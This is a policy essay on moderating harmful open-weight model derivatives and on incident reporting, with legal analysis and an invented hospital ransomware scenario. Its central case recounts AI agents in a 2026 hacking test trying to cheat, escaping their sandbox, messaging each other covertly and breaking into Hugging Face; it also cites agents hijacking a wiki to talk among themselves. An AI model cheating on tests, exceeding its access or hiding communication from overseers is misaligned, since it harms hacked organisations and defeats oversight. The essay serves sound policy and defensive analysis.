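These models are much easier to judge than the hacking ones. A model built to make pornography of one particular woman has no defensive use comparable to testing a company's network. The victim is identifiable, and the file name may reveal both who she is and what the model does. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains that Hugging Face built its policy around consent, including consent to how people's identities are represented. Hugging Face can therefore remove these models under its existing policy, but it needs people to look for them, starting with a search for celebrities' names beside sexual terms.

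Some uploaders avoid such searches by using coded names. Others split the task between two files, one that reproduces a person's face and another that makes generic pornography. Neither file necessarily breaks a rule against non-consensual pornography until someone combines them, so a platform that reviews files one at a time can miss the problem. Banning only sexual models would leave the files that reproduce faces available.

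### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, began prohibiting sexual images of real people in 2023. But Gorwa and Veale found that it appeared to review a model by hand only if the uploader had labelled it as depicting a real person. The site also let users offer rewards for models of specific people. It eventually banned all models of real people.

The wider ban came in May 2025, under pressure from the companies that process the site's card payments. A payment company can act faster than a legislature because it can threaten a site's income. It also does not have to hold a public consultation or offer users an appeal. This ban covered models for harmless fan art and satire as well as models for abuse.

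Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users used that time to organise an archive, and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai could have sent Hugging Face a list of the files' hashes before announcing the ban. Hugging Face could then have blocked identical copies automatically and used weight comparisons to look for altered ones.

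### Laws on tools for making abuse images

The EU's new ban on AI systems for making sexual abuse images may not cover a site that only stores someone else's weights.

When Gorwa and Veale examined British law on child abuse images in 2024, it already covered computer-generated "pseudo-photographs" and data that someone could convert into one. They believe such data would include a generative model in some circumstances. The law on intimate images of adults in England and Wales covers images that appear to show the victim, but it is less clear when a model that could make such an image counts as the image itself.

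In the EU, a hosting platform can become liable if it learns of specific illegal content and does not remove it promptly. A file named after a celebrity and a sexual act is easy to recognise, but Gorwa and Veale doubt that a complaint would give a host enough knowledge to make it liable if confirming the complaint required scientific analysis. American law generally exempts hosts from liability for what their users post.

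Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs" listing the information a platform needs to assess a complaint. For a hacking model, a pack might contain the uploader's description, the test prompts and a comparison with the original model. A victim of a nudification model should need to provide much less, perhaps only a link and a statement that she did not consent, and should not have to generate an abusive image of herself to prove that the model can make one.

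### What removal achieves

Woodward accepts that determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering everyone a ready-made version without them. Removing such a version from Hugging Face restores some of the difficulty, because it no longer appears in the site's search results, its download link stops working, and newcomers can no longer run it with a few clicks.

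Removal does not affect copies that people already have. In 2019, GitHub took down versions of DeepNude, an app for undressing women in photographs. Imitations kept appearing, and several were on GitHub four years later. People have also built file-sharing networks that no single company can moderate. In June 2026, AI-Radar reported on one whose makers feared that governments would restrict access to certain models, such as Chinese ones. Such a network can protect lawful research from censorship and also keep abusive models in circulation.

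How quickly Hugging Face removes a harmful derivative matters a great deal. If one spread as fast as the most popular compressed versions of GLM-5.3 did, removing it after a month would leave tens of thousands of copies in circulation, while removing it on the first day might prevent most of those downloads. Hugging Face could hold back new derivatives of a few highly capable models until someone had checked them, which would delay honest modifiers by a day or two.

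After blocking Kilcher's 4chan model, Hugging Face kept its page and the discussion online, so anyone who already had a copy could find out why it was blocked. It deleted the pages of the Xi Jinping models. For most hacking models, a short public notice would be useful, especially to companies that had built something on one without knowing its history. If a nudification model's page names the victim, Hugging Face should delete the page too.

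## Reporting and coordination after harm: lessons from the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Removing a model from a platform protects people who have not downloaded it yet. After someone uses a model to cause harm, the victim, the developer, the platforms and the authorities also have to work out what happened, and each usually holds only part of the evidence. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents used closed-weight OpenAI models running on machines OpenAI controlled, so the case shows how reporting works when a developer has detailed logs and can switch its models off.

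### From the test environment to Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and ran the models in a sandbox without direct internet access. The models could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches and stores software packages.

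OpenAI's technical report describes several missed warnings. The agents had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory since May. On 26 June they gained administrator rights to it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After Artifactory crashed on 4 July, OpenAI discovered the break-in, rebuilt the system and told JFrog about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and a day later agents reached the internet by another route.

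The agents were trying to cheat on a test and guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their own passwords while processing it. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 of the company's production machines and copied four private code repositories.

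Hugging Face's automated monitoring flagged the activity, and its staff closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials. The company reported the attack to the police and told the public on 16 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models refused to help, so staff turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. The model ran on the company's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log stayed there.

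Although Hugging Face had many AI specialists and a complete record of what the attackers did, it still could not tell whose models the agents had run on. It wrote that they might have been running on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight one.

### How the two companies matched their evidence

On 17 July OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led its security staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in somebody else's online account.

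OpenAI passed these on to Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had seen the same online account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its models' involvement the next day.

The match came nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face might have traced the server name to OpenAI without help, but a criminal would be much less likely to leave such an obvious clue.

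OpenAI could then contain the research model in ways that the developer of an open-weight model cannot. By 23 July it had shut down the work that used the model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. If one company needed more than a week to find every copy on its own machines, nobody should expect to find every copy of a model that other people have downloaded.

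OpenAI's logs also helped other victims. In its late-July updates, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had published a 23-page account of the attack, to which OpenAI contributed. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET, who said OpenAI should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI later published its technical report and let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the models' behaviour.

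A company can keep good records and still report an incident late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a separate case in which an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that a Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test.

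Sometimes the developer's monitoring misses the problem. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* covers agents, found by outside researchers, that took over an abandoned website for two months and made about 18,000 posts there, mostly to communicate with each other.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. By October the EU was also investigating Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

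Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Other lawyers and analysts disagree about whether OpenAI's incident was reportable. They dispute what harm it caused and whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

Fischer and Presta think the intrusion arguably caused none of the harms listed in the Act's definition of a serious incident. But it would easily count as a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add such breaches to the list, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline for reporting them. An escape that breaches nobody's security and does no measurable damage, as happened on the German wiki, has no obvious reporting deadline.

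It is less clear whether the Act covers unreleased models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, suggests there may be a gap in the law because the research model was unreleased and the test was internal. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rule on real-world testing applies when a model escapes from a closed test into real systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, similarly argues that the Act can apply once a company uses a system internally.

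GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement may matter here, because OpenAI described only the other model as unreleased. The case for a duty to report is fairly strong when an incident involves a model already on the EU market. OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting if a research model had acted alone. This is odd, because an unreleased model can be more dangerous than a released one, and outsiders know less about it.

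American law has similar gaps. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the intrusion met the conditions for a compulsory report in California, New York or Illinois, which all use the same definition. The hardest condition to meet was that a model's deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's officials decided that the case fell below their threshold, which supports the authors' doubt.

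Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company often cannot know whether a model was deceptive, or how much the risk has grown, before the investigation that its report is supposed to start. They would let companies send a short notice first and the details later, which seems right whenever the cause of an incident is uncertain.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would not have filled the gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill lists only a few reportable events and excludes anything that happens during structured testing. It would also require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. OpenAI shut down its research model, but the developer of a downloadable model could not shut down copies that others had already downloaded.

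GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* goes further than Arnold and Llerena. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to attribute an agent's actions, and rules on which data developers must preserve. These proposals would have helped in July because OpenAI had the data, but the developer of an open-weight model may have none to preserve.

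A company that publishes a model's weights commercially cannot rely on the exclusion for internal research, which settles one of the legal doubts. The company's difficulty is finding out that an incident has happened.

### An invented attack on a hospital

Suppose a Chinese developer releases Lantern, an open-weight model large enough to count as a systemic-risk model under EU rules. One modifier fine-tunes it for programming. A second trains that version on reports of software flaws. An anonymous third modifier removes the refusals and posts the result as Lantern-Zero on two hosting platforms, one American and one Chinese. Neither page lists a parent model.

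Somebody then rents machines from a cloud company under a false name, runs Lantern-Zero on them and breaks into the computer systems of a hospital in Belgium. The attacker locks the patient records and demands money. For four days the hospital cancels operations and sends ambulances elsewhere, and a patient whose treatment comes too late suffers permanent harm.

The hospital's staff are the first to discover the attack, because they cannot open their files. They may never learn that the attacker used a model. Thousands of actions in a short time would suggest an AI agent, as they did at Hugging Face, but a hospital is less likely to have people who can recognise the pattern. Lantern's developer, the modifiers and the platforms know nothing about the attack. The cloud company knows only that a customer is using a lot of computing power.

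Investigators' best chance of identifying the model is to recover it from the rented machines. If they trace the attack to the cloud company in time, they may find the weights and compare the file's hash with those of files on the main platforms. An exact match would lead them to Lantern-Zero within minutes. If the attacker had altered the file, investigators could still compare its weights with those of known models, which might reveal that it came from Lantern.

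But cloud companies reuse their machines, and an attacker will probably erase the disk afterward. Investigators could then learn from the hospital's own logs what the attacker did, but not which model the attacker used. GovAI's proposed rules on preserving data apply to frontier developers, and would be more useful here if they also covered cloud companies. At a minimum, a cloud company could copy a suspect's disk as soon as the police or a victim's security team asked, and keep the copy until a court decided who could see it.

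The hospital has to report the attack quickly to Belgium's cybersecurity authority, and to the data protection authority if it exposed patients' data. Neither report has to identify an AI model. Lantern's developer does not have to inform the AI Office until it learns that its model was involved. The modifiers probably have no duty to report, because none of them used enough computing power to become a provider under the Act. The platforms and the cloud company have no duty under the Act either. The AI Office could easily first learn of the attack from the press.

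If investigators did contact Lantern's developer, it might hesitate to file a report that seemed to accept blame. The Commission has tried to prevent this by making clear, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer could still worry about lawsuits, but an early report that its model "may have been involved" would do the developer less damage than a late one.

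Criminal law fits the hospital attack better than it fits the July intrusion. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American anti-hacking law requires someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and no one at OpenAI appears to have intended it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent". The hospital's attacker plainly had criminal intent, but the police do not know who the attacker is.

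Several companies could each block part of what the attacker used. The cloud company could close the account. Each platform could delete its own copy of Lantern-Zero, but the American platform would not have to tell the Chinese one. Lantern's developer could only ask them to act. A 2024 article in Tech Policy Press concludes that few or none of a developer's usual emergency measures, such as blocking users or switching off features, work once the weights are public.

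Other hospitals need a warning most urgently. They need to know which software flaw let the attacker in, how to fix it and what traces to look for in their own systems. The attacked hospital's security staff can supply this even if they never identify the model as Lantern-Zero, since its name would hardly help the other hospitals.

People who run Lantern-Zero or a related model should get a different warning. A security firm may be using Lantern-Zero for lawful tests, and it would want to know that the police are looking for the model. Nobody has a list of such firms, but the platforms could notify account holders who downloaded the model. This would miss people who downloaded it anonymously or got it from a friend.

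The warning would also have to specify which Lantern derivatives are affected. The first modifier's programming model had nothing to do with the missing refusals, so companies that rely on it have no reason to stop. An honest modifier could lose most of their users over a vague notice about "Lantern derivatives".

Deleting Lantern-Zero does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded, including the attacker's. It also leaves the parent model online, so someone else could remove its refusals again. Investigators cannot recover prompts that nobody logged, so they may never learn whether the attacker used the model to find a way into the hospital or only to write the ransom note. The difference matters for policy because only the first use would show that the model substantially helped the attacker.

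### Software patches and product recalls

Proposals for improving reporting and coordination often borrow from software security. When a researcher finds a flaw in a program, they tell its maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and customers install it. A public list gives each flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. OpenAI and JFrog followed this routine in July. OpenAI reported the flaws that its agents had exploited in Artifactory and helped JFrog check the fixes. One of the flaws was listed as CVE-2026-66384, and other companies that use Artifactory can look up that number to see whether they need to update.

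The same routine would work for the flaw that let the attacker into the hospital, but it would work badly for the model. Lantern's developer cannot usefully send out a fix for Lantern-Zero, because people chose it for its lack of refusals and can ignore any update. An honest company running the second modifier's version might welcome a safer Lantern, but it would lack everything the two modifiers had added, so somebody would have to repeat their training.

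Software researchers also keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready, which gives the maker a reason to hurry and limits how long the secrecy lasts. A weakness in published weights may never have a fix, so a researcher who discovers that Lantern can write reliable ransomware would have no such deadline and would have to decide how long to stay quiet. A reasonable compromise would be to warn the platforms and likely victims privately, then publish the finding without the method.

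Product recalls are a poorer comparison. A car maker that discovers faulty brakes can stop production, find most owners through registration records and repair the cars, and nearly all the owners want working brakes. Lantern-Zero has no register of owners, anyone can copy the file, and the most dangerous users don't want it fixed. It is also unclear who should run the recall, since Lantern's developer did not remove the refusals and nobody knows who did.

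Food recalls are a more useful example because the batch number on each packet lets shops remove one contaminated batch and keep selling the rest. A hash can similarly identify an exact model file, so platforms could use it to remove Lantern-Zero while leaving Lantern and the two harmless derivatives available. But unlike a batch number, a hash changes whenever someone alters the file.

### Five ways to pass on a warning

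In the hospital case, the people who have information need a way to get it to the people who can act on it. The table compares five designs for this, some of which already exist.

| Design | Status | Members | Powers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | A 2025 proposal; some developers have their own programmes | Researchers, developers and a central coordinator | None to force a fix | An anonymous modifier will not respond |
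| OECD common reporting framework | Published in 2025; voluntary | Any government or organisation that adopts it | None; it is a standard format | Too slow for an urgent warning |
| Information-sharing centres | Well established in healthcare; the US government proposed one for AI in 2025 | Organisations in one industry | Alerts to members | Modifiers and many small deployers do not belong |
| Shared list of harmful derivatives | An idea, with no known public list for language models | Hosting platforms and cloud companies | Each member could block listed files under its own terms | A small change to a file defeats exact matching |
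| US-China incident channel | Announced in September 2026 | The two governments | No published powers | No published rules on which incidents qualify |

Longpre and colleagues (2025) set out the first design in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. A researcher who found a flaw in a model would describe it in a standard report. Developers would run programmes to receive these reports and promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith. Because one flaw can affect many models, a coordinating centre would pass the report to everybody who might need it.

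This would help most before an attack. If a researcher noticed that Lantern-Zero was unusually good at breaking into hospital software, one report could reach Lantern's developer and both platforms. Without a coordinator, the researcher would have to find the right contact at each of them. The promise not to sue would also matter, because some model licences forbid modifications that researchers need to make to test a model properly. But Lantern-Zero's maker removed the refusals on purpose and would not regard their absence as a flaw, so the centre would have to send its reports mainly to the platforms.

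The OECD has published 29 common criteria for describing AI incidents. If Belgium and South Korea both used them, their officials could more easily see that two attacks involved the same model. The European Commission (2025) seeks to align its draft guidance on high-risk systems with the OECD framework "wherever possible". That guidance does not cover the separate reports that developers make about general-purpose models with systemic risk, which would include Lantern's.

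The OECD has a separate term, "hazard", for an event that could plausibly have led to harm. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* observes that EU legislators instead defined a serious incident by the harm it has already caused. The OECD's approach would make it easier to record a case like the German wiki, where agents escaped but did no obvious damage. For a derivative model, the most useful details to record would be the file's hash, its likely parent models and how certain the investigators were, though none of this would reach another hospital on the day of the attack.

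Information-sharing centres are designed to work that quickly. Health-ISAC, the healthcare industry's centre, lets its members exchange warnings about attacks. The Belgian hospital could send it the traces the attacker left, and other members could search their own systems for the same traces that day. The centre can usually leave out the victim's name, which makes a hospital more willing to share. Of the five designs, this one is the most useful for limiting harm in the first few days, and it does not depend on identifying the model.

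An information-sharing centre for AI would bring in the companies that know about models. President Trump's AI Action Plan proposed one in July 2025, under the Department of Homeland Security. Earlier that year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But a group of large closed-model developers would have little information to share about Lantern-Zero. An AI centre would need to include hosting platforms, cloud companies and Chinese developers, some of which might distrust an American security agency.

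Governments could do more to connect such groups. Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to pass what they learn from incident reports to companies that may be vulnerable. They also note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. Such an agreement could help if a Belgian investigation revealed something an American cloud company needed to know, but negotiating one during an emergency would take too long.

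A shared list of harmful derivatives would be simpler to start. Platforms already use lists of hashes to block known images of child sexual abuse without sharing the images. If the American platform added Lantern-Zero's hash to a similar list, the Chinese platform could block the same file within hours, and cloud companies could check for it when a customer used their model-hosting services. Comparing weights would catch some altered copies, but a person should review those matches because a legitimate derivative could have very similar weights.

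The list should contain hashes rather than names or links, which attackers could use to find harmful models. Uploaders should be able to appeal. The members would also have to agree on which hacking models count as harmful, since security firms use some of them too. A government might push to add models it disliked for political reasons. Platforms could limit that risk by starting with models that investigators had linked to a serious crime.

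The fifth design, the US-China channel, has the most powerful members and the least public detail. The American government announced it, along with a bilateral dialogue on AI, after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could matter for open-weight models because many of the best ones are Chinese, while many of the companies that store and run them are American. In the hospital case, American officials could use the channel to ask for help reaching the Chinese platform or Lantern's developer.

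They might not think a ransom attack in Belgium was important enough, because governments tend to reserve such channels for events that could start a crisis between them. Neither Belgium nor the EU is a member of this channel. Uuk reported in October that the EU has backed a separate initiative, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries, to create an international body to monitor AI safety. The body does not exist yet, and the US government opposes international regulation of AI.

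The platforms do not have to wait for any of these governments. If the American and Chinese platforms each named a person to receive warnings, the American platform could send Lantern-Zero's hash to the Chinese one on the day it confirmed the match.
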